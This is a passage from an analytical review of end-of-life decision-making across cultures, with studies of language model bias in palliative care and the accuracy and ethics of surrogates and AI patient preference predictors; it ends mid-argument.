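*Views and Experiences with End-of-Life Medical Care* (Hamel, Wu and Brodie, 2017) compared adults in the United States, Italy, Brazil and Japan. Fierce Healthcare reports that 56% of Americans had had a serious conversation with a spouse or relative about end-of-life care, compared with 48% of Italians, 34% of Brazilians and 31% of Japanese. People within each country also differed considerably. Only 11% of Americans had told a doctor what they wanted.

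For some people, silence is a way of dying well. In *Bridging Formal Health Services and Community Care*, a study of migrants in Australia, a Mandarin speaker described a Chinese tradition of privacy: "Don't bother other people. It's my own suffering." But how much migrants knew about death and end-of-life services depended more on how long they had lived in Australia than on the language they spoke at home.

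In the four-country survey, majorities in every country wanted to die at home, but KFF, the health research organisation that ran it with *The Economist*, reported that fewer expected to. Dying patients can answer differently. *Reasons for and Congruence Between Preferred and Actual Place of Death* followed more than 2,600 people with terminal cancer in palliative care units in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and only 13–22% preferred to die at home. These patients had already entered a unit, so people determined to stay at home were probably missing. Still, a system that applied Japan's national majority to a patient in one of these units would usually be wrong. It also could not infer a patient's preference from the place of death, because 82–96% died in a hospital or hospice and home deaths were rare even among those who wanted one.

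### The patient that palliative care has in mind

In *A 'Good Death', for Whom?*, Rizvi argues that palliative care grew from one cultural assumption, that in a good death the individual makes informed choices and documents them. Her main example is a study of elders among the Ojibwe, an Indigenous people of North America. Many of the elders saw no need for advance directives because they expected younger relatives to look after them. Rizvi says that health services interpreted this as non-compliance. She also describes Muslim and Jewish patients who had no objection to palliative care but could not get halal or kosher food, or a bed facing Mecca. She worries that an AI trained on past practice would spread the same assumptions to every hospital that used it and make them look like neutral data.

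Her article is an opinion piece, but researchers have made similar criticisms. *Exploring the Social and Cultural Influences on Advance Care Planning Engagement* warns that a model of care planning based mainly on Western practice may not suit people elsewhere. This matters because full treatment is usually the default. An Ojibwe elder who wrote no directive because her family knew what to do could receive treatment that neither she nor they wanted.

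People who do not want to fill in a form can still have wishes about their care, however. The Mandarin and Cantonese speakers with cancer in *Supporting Advance Care Planning Among Mandarin and Cantonese Speaking Communities* thought that advance care planning did not fit their culture, yet nearly all of them had clear views about the care they wanted at the end of life. *Ritualized relational autonomy in Chinese end-of-life care* argues that Confucian family duty and a patient's self-determination are compatible. It proposes a care agreement that sets out the patient's preferences and the limits of what relatives owe, followed by structured family meetings.

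*Empowering Patient Autonomy* relays Levy's argument that Western patients, too, typically decide with relatives and friends, and so are "individualists in theory but not in practice".

All this supports the claim that nearly every tradition gives the patient's wishes some weight, though the amount varies. If a mother has refused a ventilator and her son insists on one, American law and many families would settle the dispute differently. *Who defines good and bad?* questions whether individual autonomy is a universal principle but also looks for limits to what a family may decide. Rizvi's criticism is convincing against a system that expects everyone to decide alone and in writing, but it is a much weaker reason not to find out what the patient wants.

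### What language models do with a patient's background

Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Palliative Care Adversarial Dataset, a set of questions they first released in 2025. One hundred of the questions were provocative, and many had a false premise, such as "Why do all Black patients want to go to the hospital when they die?" Another 84 items were pairs of scenarios that differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care physicians in Canada and Britain graded every answer.

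The graders marked bias in 33% of their gradings of the provocative questions, most often because GPT-4o had accepted the premise. They marked it in 26% of their gradings of the pairs. But the graders often disagreed. At least one of them saw bias in 57% of the pairs, while a majority saw it in only 15%. The answers date from July 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The questions are still useful because other researchers can put them to newer models.

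One pair of questions was about whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain. GPT-4o recommended them for both the white and the Hispanic patient, but for the Hispanic patient it added that the doctor should consider cultural factors, talk openly with the family and address fears such as addiction. All three graders called this stereotyping, and two thought it might lead a doctor to withhold opioids. The advice is sensible, since many dying people fear addiction, but it should not have been given for only one patient. A developer could satisfy the test by deleting the advice, but it would be better to ask the white patient about his fears as well.

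Professionals disagree about the graders' standard that the two answers should usually be the same. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 people in medicine, language technology and anthropology whether an AI should answer a medical question the same way in every language or adapt to the culture that goes with the language. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany chose adaptation, as did at least 75% of anthropologists in each country. The question forced a single choice, but most respondents would probably agree that how to break bad news might depend on language while how a drug works does not. Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach serves patients better.

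They warn against using language as a stand-in for culture, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. But language still affects models' answers. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated the same description of depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, in English than in Chinese.

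Tests that change the language or country of an end-of-life case are hard to find. The closest is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and whether to question a doctor. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). The study compared these scores with answers from the World Values Survey, which polls people on subjects such as religion, family and authority.

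On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of the Japanese. That may be right, but Japan also had the highest survey score for individualism of the ten countries. A model that gave everybody the same moderately individualist advice would seem too individualist for Nigerians and not individualist enough for the Japanese, even if it had learned no stereotype of Japan. The survey score also reflects attitudes to things like divorce and religion, which may not match a patient's wishes about whether her son should hear her prognosis first.

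The language of the prompt had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the model. When the prompt stated the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice about 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. An interpreter who typed a patient's words in English could therefore shift the advice slightly, in a direction the doctor could not easily determine.

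Treating all patients alike can also hide the assumption that each of them wants to hear a diagnosis directly. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 deliver diagnoses such as pancreatic cancer to European, African and Asian patients, and found no significant difference in empathy between the three groups. But the prompt told the models to speak directly to the patient, which left no room to find out whether the patient wanted the news or whether someone else should hear it first.

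### Stereotyping a patient or ignoring her culture

Suppose Keiko, 74, is in a Chicago hospital with advanced lung cancer. Her record lists her as Japanese and Buddhist. She wants to hear her prognosis herself. If her lungs fail, she wants a ventilator for a few days so her brother can get there from Osaka.

A system that uses her background might infer that the doctor should speak to her family first, that nobody should mention death directly and that a Buddhist would not want to be kept alive by a machine. It could cite evidence for each inference, including the 5% disclosure figure from Japan, but all three would be wrong. A system that ignores her background would apply its defaults and tell her the prognosis, which happens to be what she wants, but its advice on the ventilator might not suit her.

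Now suppose another patient, Haruko, has an identical record but wants her son to hear the prognosis and make the decisions. The first system would handle the disclosure well for her, but the second would tell her a prognosis she did not want to hear. As with Alice and Ruth, neither system can be right about both women.

The Indian survey shows how often such rules would fail. Among its 133 patients, a system that assumed the patient decides alone would have been right for 28. One that assumed Indian families decide for the patient would have been right for only 17, so this stereotype does worse than the Western default. Assuming a shared decision would have been right for about 88, which still leaves a third of the patients with a way of deciding they did not choose.

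Cultural knowledge is therefore mostly useful for knowing what to ask. A doctor who has read the Japanese figures will check whether Keiko wants to hear her prognosis before telling her. That check is worthwhile for every patient, given the 29% of Americans with metastatic cancer who did not ask to know their life expectancy. Adding cultural details to a prompt also has a drawback, because *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) found that they made models less accurate on medical questions.

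### Asking patients how they want decisions made

The obvious remedy is to ask each patient how much they want to know, who else should be told and who should decide. Some clinicians already do. *Implementing advance care planning with people from ethnic minority backgrounds with cancer* describes an Australian nurse who asks patients which words are acceptable to them and their family, and a doctor who asks whether they are happy for a particular relative to speak for them. Asking also deals with the objection that autonomy is a Western value, because a patient who wants her son to decide can say so, and following her choice respects both her and her family's way of doing things.

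Asking a patient "If it were serious, would you want to know?" just after a scan is alarming. Clinicians can avoid this by asking every patient at the first appointment, before there is any news. Translation is also difficult. Clinicians and interpreters in the Australian study said that word-for-word translations of terms like "palliative care" could be wrong or distressing.

Relatives in the room may also influence the answer. One of the Australian doctors likes to meet the patient and family together first and ask them to nominate one person to speak. That suits a family that agrees, but a woman who doesn't want her eldest son in charge may not say so in front of him. It would be safer to start with a short private conversation, using an interpreter who isn't a relative.

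Clinicians can respect a wish without knowing whether it is cultural. Andrew Carroll, an Arizona physician, told Cronkite News about a 71-year-old Japanese woman with stage 1 breast cancer who declined treatment and later died. He had talked to her with her family present, but said he did not know whether her reason was personal or cultural. He accepted her decision and offered pain relief. He did need to know, however, whether she understood that early breast cancer is usually curable.

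### Why equal accuracy is not enough for an AI surrogate

Some researchers have proposed AI surrogates, systems that would use a patient's records and other data to infer their wishes once they have lost capacity. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that the usual tests of fairness are not enough for these systems, and notes that no hospital uses one yet.

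A surrogate can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat one of them worse. For example, two groups might each have 100 patients, 50 who want resuscitation and 50 who do not, and the system might be wrong about 20 patients in each group.

| | Wants resuscitation, system advises against it | Refuses resuscitation, system advises it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 15 | 80% |
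| Group B | 15 | 5 | 80% |

Patients in group B who want resuscitation are three times as likely to be denied it. A stricter test, equalised odds, would detect this because it requires each kind of error to be equally common in both groups. Ahmad thinks even this test is inadequate. He would have developers penalise mistaken orders against resuscitation more heavily, because they can end a life, whereas clinicians or relatives can still review a mistaken recommendation to resuscitate. That is a reasonable default, but for someone like Ruth, unwanted resuscitation would also be a serious harm that nobody could undo.

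Another common test, demographic parity, requires the system to recommend an outcome equally often in every group. Black patients in the United States have fewer do-not-resuscitate orders than white patients, and Ahmad points out that the cause could be mistrust, poor communication or a real difference in what people want. Forcing the rates to match would override any real difference. Yet his list of possible audit measures includes a gap of less than five percentage points between groups. If 60% of one group and 45% of another did not want resuscitation, a surrogate that was right about every patient would have a 15-point gap and fail. A large gap is a good reason to look for the cause, but not a sufficient reason to fail a system.

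Ahmad's main claim is that a fair surrogate must represent the patient's values, relationships and worldview. For example, a woman might refuse a ventilator if the choice were hers, but have always wanted her eldest daughter to make such choices. A surrogate that accurately predicted her refusal would still take the decision away from the daughter she trusted. For Confucian families, Ahmad suggests a system that helps relatives reach agreement instead of predicting a single preference.

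His proposals risk the same stereotyping, because he describes one way of deciding for each tradition and says that surrogates in Muslim settings should encode Islamic values. Some Muslim patients will want something else. He also says that models based on one patient's own data would do much better than models of populations, and that approach seems safer. Researchers could test for this kind of fairness by asking patients, while they still have capacity, what they would choose and who should choose, then scoring the surrogate on both answers.

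## Accuracy studies of predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Nobody can check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want, because only the patient could confirm it. Researchers therefore test surrogates and algorithms on people who can still answer for themselves. Each participant reads about an imaginary future illness and says whether they would want a particular treatment. A surrogate, such as the participant's daughter, separately reads the same description and predicts the participant's answer. An algorithm can make its own prediction from data about the participant. The score is the percentage of answers predicted correctly.

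In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) quote a typical scenario. A stroke has left a patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks the patient is unlikely to wake. The question is whether the patient would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if her heart stopped.

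A correct prediction shows that the daughter knows how her mother answers this question while she is well, but not what Ruth would want in the coma. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains why no test can settle that. There may be no record of her wishes, and she can't supply one now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her afterwards. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. The same obstacles apply to relatives, doctors and software, so the test can still show which of them predicts best, as long as they all answer the same questions.

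The score is also likely to be higher than the predictor's accuracy about what patients want once they fall ill, because they can change their minds. Suppose a predictor gets 80% of Ruth's yes-or-no answers right today, and 80% of her answers would stay the same until she falls ill. If the errors and the changes of mind are unrelated, the predictions would match her later wishes 68% of the time: 64% where the predictor was right and she kept her view (0.8 × 0.8), plus 4% where it was wrong and she changed her mind (0.2 × 0.2).

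### How well relatives predict

The accuracy usually cited for human surrogates is also 68%, by coincidence. It comes from a 2006 review in which Shalowitz's team pooled 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Results vary a lot between studies. For scenarios with a cognitively impaired patient, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a range from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

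Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or discussed treatment with them, though both steps are often suggested. The evidence on discussion is mixed, however. In a small 1994 study of 50 pairs, listed in the dementia review, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study, also small at 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher did better than those who had not. Several other studies found that physicians predict even less well than surrogates, so handing the decision to the doctor would not improve accuracy.

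Surrogates tend to think they know more than they do. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over about their own end-of-life wishes and their partner's, and compared the answers within each couple. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but 41.8% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. People who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes "very well" were more accurate than people who said they knew little, by about half a question out of three. Some couples may have filled in the forms together, in which case the true accuracy was lower.

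### Guessing the majority answer

Whether 68% accuracy is good depends on how much patients disagree with each other. If 95% of patients refuse a treatment, someone who has never met the patient can be right 95% of the time by always predicting refusal.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* illustrates this with 200 pairs of patients and surrogates and four hypothetical strokes. Each patient chose between tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, and one alternative. Surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 76.5% of the time overall. The last column of the table is derived from the patients' own answers.

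| Alternative to tPA | Surrogates correct | Always guessing the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive randomised trial | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates did worse than the majority guess every time. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. In the top row, chance alone would produce about 95.1% agreement, so kappa is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. In the bottom row it is −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

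The comparison is a little unfair to relatives, because the majority preference is known only after patients have been surveyed. Guessing that preference also gives the wrong answer for every patient in the minority, and a surrogate's personal knowledge ought to matter most for these patients. But the surrogates in this study seldom recognised them. They identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug, two of the 19 who wanted the procedure and nine of the 43 who wanted to join the standard trial.

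The Swiss couples show the same pattern. If they lost capacity and doctors thought it unlikely to return, 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment. Only 81.3% of partners predicted the answer correctly, while 8.4% got it wrong and the rest did not know. Among the partners who made a prediction, about 91% were right, which is below the 94.6% accuracy of predicting that everyone would forgo treatment.

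### How surrogates' own values enter

Some errors occur because surrogates use their own wishes as a guide, which works reasonably well if couples want similar things but poorly otherwise. Suppose 65% of people want resuscitation and partners' wishes are unrelated. Surrogates who always predict their own preference will be right when both partners want it (0.65 × 0.65) or neither does (0.35 × 0.35), or about 55% of the time. Always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

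*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness, once with dementia and once without. The researchers randomly varied other details, such as the treatment and whether the patient had an advance directive. Respondents favoured life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% of cases with it. People who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it.

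Even when a patient's directive asked for life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. Some of the overall gap could reflect a reasonable guess, since many people would want less treatment if they had dementia, but that doesn't explain the result for these patients. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues also report the opposite error, in which respondents chose life-extending treatment that patients without dementia did not want. Respondents leaned towards their own wishes when the patient's were unclear.

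The patients in these experiments were invented and had no true preferences, so the experiments measure what influences a choice, not how accurate it is. The descriptions also left out the chance of survival and the severity of the dementia, which a real surrogate would ask about. Still, the results suggest that a relative's mistakes are not random. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. The study also suggests that some errors come from different attitudes to risk. For example, a daughter might know exactly how her mother feels about life on a ventilator and still misjudge how large a risk of it her mother would accept.

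### Predicting from people like the patient

If the majority answer is so hard to improve on, a survey might predict a patient's wishes better than a relative. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm for this, called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations and record facts such as age, sex and religion. When a patient could no longer decide, the doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, and the program would use the choices of similar people to estimate the probability that the patient would want the treatment.

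Shalowitz and colleagues had already tested a crude prediction rule in 2007. They based it on American surveys suggesting that most people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and do not want it otherwise. They applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases.

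This result is striking because the rule used only the patient's prognosis, but the test was easy. The team left out scenarios that the survey data did not cover, and surrogates scored ten points higher on the remaining scenarios than on the full set. Many scenarios also gave no odds of recovery, so the team had the rule predict "no" wherever the wording sounded negative and "yes" wherever it sounded positive. The rule predicts what most people would want given the prognosis, so its tie with surrogates is more evidence that relatives, on average, add little to what a survey could provide.

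Eighteen years later, Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning predictor of this kind in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The first of their three models used only demographic data, the second used data that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. The team trained each model on four-fifths of the sample, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing, so that no model was tested on people it had learned from.

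Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models beat the participants' partners. Starke and colleagues also describe the result as equal to or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. The comparison with partners is more useful because it concerns the same people and the same question. The 68% from the older studies comes from different scenarios, some of which were probably harder.

The majority guess is harder to beat. In the same national survey, 65.2% of the 1,469 people Meier and colleagues analysed in 2023 wanted resuscitation, as did 63.3% of the sample in the couples study. Neither group is exactly the one Starke's team used, but always predicting "yes" would probably have been right about 63% to 65% of the time. The best model improved on that by about five to seven percentage points, or roughly 100 to 130 more correct predictions among 1,811 people. Its lead over partners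 was larger if "no idea" counts as a wrong answer, because partners can decline to guess but the model always answers.

Greater accuracy does not guarantee better care. If 65 of 100 people want resuscitation and 35 do not, predicting "yes" for everyone is 65% accurate and would lead to 35 unwanted resuscitations. A model with 71% accuracy might correctly identify 15 of the 35 refusals but also predict refusal for nine people who want resuscitation. This is better only if wrongly withholding resuscitation is less than 15/9, or about 1.7, times as bad as performing it against someone's wishes. Ahmad, who would penalise mistaken orders against resuscitation more heavily, might prefer predicting "yes" for everyone.

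The survey question was about resuscitation in the person's current state of health, which also limits what the model could learn. In the couples study, 85% of people rated their health as good or better. Many would answer differently about a cardiac arrest in the last stage of cancer, which is when a hospital would be most likely to use a predictor. Even a model that predicted every answer correctly would reproduce choices based on respondents' overestimates of how often resuscitation works.

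### Learning from one patient's choices

Earp's group wants to replace the survey with information about the individual. Their personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, is a language model meant to predict a patient's treatment preferences from that patient's own words or choices. They originally proposed fine-tuning the model (training it further) on material such as emails, blog posts and social media activity. In early 2026, Earp and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

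To support the idea, they cite a language model built from interviews that reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. That is encouraging, but the answers mostly concerned everyday attitudes, and knowing a person's background may be less helpful for decisions about dying. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that a person's life story was a poor guide to their end-of-life choices. Even a large collection of emails about work and holidays could have the same weakness.

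Past choices between treatments are more relevant. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on data from a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options described by several features. The 50 patients were synthetic, with answers generated by computer from those of real people who had had cancer. Each answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. It was most accurate when the two treatments were very different.

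This test says little about whether GPT-4 can tell one patient from another. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the preferences in the earlier work as homogeneous, so GPT-4 could succeed by working out what the average patient wanted. They then generated 605 kidney patients whose priorities differed. Each chose six times between two donor kidneys that varied in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted one held-out choice per patient, with these results:

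| Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | Accuracy | GPT-4's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 78.2% | about 79% |
| 5 | 80.0% | about 79% |

After seeing a single choice, GPT-4 was right three-quarters of the time, probably because nearly everyone prefers a kidney that works for longer. Seeing four more choices raised its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. That gain is the part of its accuracy that could reflect knowledge of the individual, but the margins of error overlap. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on average. If this also held for individual predictions, it would help doctors know which ones to distrust. But synthetic patients are more consistent than real ones, because they weigh the same few features by the same formula every time, apart from some random variation.

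*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a study with real people, was less favourable. It used the choices of 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two strangers should receive a kidney. The team showed language models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. They also fitted two simple models to the 20 decisions shown: a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a small neural network.

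| Predictor | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

The other four language models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the 20 decisions contained enough information to predict a person's choices fairly well, but the language models made little use of it. This resembles the finding that models can restate a patient's values without acting on them. However, these models are old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest tested, improved the most. Choosing between two strangers also differs from choosing for oneself, so the percentages may not carry over to end-of-life care.

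A simple model such as a decision tree could make the prediction. It takes very little computing power to run, and a doctor can read its rules. But it needs the same few features in every case, such as age and number of dependants, and patients' reasons rarely fit that form. It could not use Alice's requirement that chemotherapy keep her alive until the birth unless somebody had included that as a feature. A language model might be better used to interview the patient and turn her answers into data for a simpler model.

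### Training an agent with dilemmas

Another approach is to collect the examples in conversation, using the kind of decision the agent will later have to predict. Sim, Foong and colleagues built such an agent with GPT-4o in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025). Participants imagined having a cancer that got worse in stages. In one scenario it had become incurable but they had one or two years to live, and in another chemotherapy had left them bedbound. In a later one they had only weeks to live and their relatives disagreed about resuscitation. After each round, the software added the participant's answers to the agent's next prompt. This only simulates training, because the model itself doesn't change, but fine-tuning would have been too slow for a live session.

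The National University of Singapore is developing a P4 that also learns from scenarios. It is meant to capture how a person's priorities shift between situations and to show which values led to each suggestion. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no figure for relatives' predictions or for guessing the majority preference.

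Thiha and colleagues (2026) compared their agent with relatives acting as surrogates. They call their method dilemma training because the agent learns about the patient from the patient's responses to hard choices. In a test with 12 patient-surrogate pairs, the agent correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' answers. Surrogates predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% when they could consult the agent.

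These percentages correspond to 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, with five questions for each of the 12 pairs. If we treat the 60 answers as independent, the plausible range is roughly 70% to 90% for the agent and 43% to 67% for the unaided surrogates. The true ranges are wider, because five answers from one patient provide less information than one answer from each of five patients. The agent's lead is probably too large to be chance, but 12 pairs are too few to show whether it would hold for other patients, other illnesses or families who make decisions differently. The surrogates may also have scored low because the dilemmas were harder than the scenarios in older studies.

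The agent also had an advantage because it had learned from the patient's own answers to similar dilemmas. Giving those answers to the surrogate would show whether the benefit comes from the software or from asking the patient. If a daughter who had read them also scored about 80%, a printed questionnaire might help nearly as much.

With the agent's help, the surrogates gave only four more correct answers, a gain that could easily be chance. Copying its answer every time would have added 16. If they were equally likely to switch whether the agent was right or wrong, they followed it in only about a quarter of the cases where it disagreed with them. That would fit the Swiss finding that most people think they already know their partner's wishes, and it would also be a sensible reaction to an adviser with no track record. Before relying on the agent, a daughter could check how well it predicted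 some of her mother's answers that it had not learned from. She might still reject its advice because she believes the decision should not rest on prediction alone, and greater accuracy would not resolve that ethical objection.

### When the wording changes the prediction

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that anyone could make a P4 reliable, because irrelevant features of a prompt, such as politeness, punctuation and word choice, often change a language model's answer. A doctor who writes "Would she want CPR?" might get a different prediction from one who writes "Should we attempt resuscitation?", and neither would know which prediction matched what the patient would want. The best wording for one model may not suit another, and fine-tuning can change which wording works. Sharadin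 therefore doubts that researchers could validate a prompt for every situation in which a hospital might use one.

He raises a similar problem about the training data. One developer might train a P4 on a patient's public posts and another on her private emails, and the two systems could give different predictions about whether she would want a ventilator. The proposal includes no way for the doctor to decide which prediction to trust.

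Dickerson's team measured part of the wording problem by asking models for their own choice between two patients who needed a kidney. Describing patient B before patient A changed the choice in 36% of cases for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 21% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reordering the cases changed it in 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Nearly all the changes came in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependants, a feature on which the models showed no strong preference. A P4's predictions could be similarly unstable for patients whose wishes are hard to read, for whom doctors would most want its help.

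Earp and colleagues accept that wording matters but reply that developers can reduce its effect. Developers could test many prompts in advance and let doctors choose only from the ones that work well. They could also put the same question in several ways and combine the answers. If 19 of 20 versions predict that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, the wording hardly matters, but if the split is 11 to 9, her doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain. Earp and colleagues add that humans are sensitive to wording too. This includes both surrogates and the patients whose answers serve as the standard, so even a very good predictor will sometimes disagree with the patient.

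The reply is convincing about consistency, but a consistent prediction can still be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change its preferred patient in any of Dickerson's three prompt tests, yet it correctly predicted individual people's decisions only 64.2% of the time. Asking a model the same question in 20 ways would not reveal an error that all 20 answers share. To find such errors, developers would have to compare the predictions with patients' real answers, and repeat this whenever they changed the model or the prompt.

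### Testing closer to the real decision

Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, which could come closer to the situation in which a hospital would use a predictor. The predictor would use only older information about these people, and researchers would compare its output with what they say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Participants could include patients waiting for a major operation, some of whom will spend days unconscious on a ventilator. If their answers before and after the operation differed, the study would also show how much of the predictor's error comes from patients changing their minds.

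Such a study would be slow, and the second comparison would leave out the patients who die or never regain capacity, for whom the prediction mattered most. It would also have to account for the circumstances of the decision. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that existing proposals overlook the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and uses intensive care after a severe brain injury as its example. Doctors there may have to act within hours, before anyone knows how much the patient will recover. Ruth might accept a ventilator for three days while the outlook is uncertain and refuse one for three months once the outlook is clear. A predictor that gives only one answer about ventilators would be wrong at one of those times.

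## Arguments and surveys on whether prediction respects the patient

Even a predictor that was never wrong might fail to respect the patient. If an official correctly predicted every citizen's vote and filled in the ballots to match, the candidate the citizens preferred would win, but none of them would have voted. Unlike those citizens, Ruth is unconscious and cannot decide for herself. Ethicists disagree about whether following a correct prediction that she would refuse a ventilator respects her autonomy (her right to run her own life) or only gives her the treatment she would have wanted.

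### Statistics about other people

If 80% of women of Ruth's age and religion refuse long-term ventilation, a predictor based on surveys might predict that she would too. Critics objected that what other women want is the wrong kind of reason for withholding a ventilator from Ruth, even if the prediction is correct. In 2018 Sharadin called this the problem of naked statistical evidence. The same problem comes up in court. If 90% of a stadium's crowd got in without paying, any given spectator probably did too, but a judge would not convict anyone on that figure alone.

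Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a model that learns that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after brain damage. Even if the correlation were real, a patient's taste in food and films would not be a good reason to let her die.

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) summarises a defence by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who argue that statistics violate autonomy only when they alone settle the matter, not when doctors and relatives weigh them with everything else they know. The comparison with a court also has a limit. A judge who lacks proper evidence can acquit, but a hospital has no neutral option, because keeping Ruth on a ventilator against her wishes would wrong her too. Ventilating everyone who has no directive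 takes no more account of her values than using a survey does.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp's group accepted the criticism and proposed the P4 in response. They argued that a model trained on material from one patient, such as her past treatment decisions, would more directly reflect her own reasons and values. According to Marchegiani, they described five versions. Four differ in what the model learns from: emails and social media posts, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, answers from experiments designed to bring out a person's values, or information from relatives. The other starts from a model trained on population surveys and health data instead of general text.

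### Whether autonomy is more than getting the right treatment

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that a P4 would not respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy even if it always identified the right treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, set out the argument he is attacking:

1. Substituted judgment makes it possible to respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy.
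2. Respecting her autonomy means choosing what she would choose.
3. To do that, a surrogate has to identify her treatment preferences.
4. A P4 can identify them.
5. Using a P4 therefore makes it possible to respect her autonomy.

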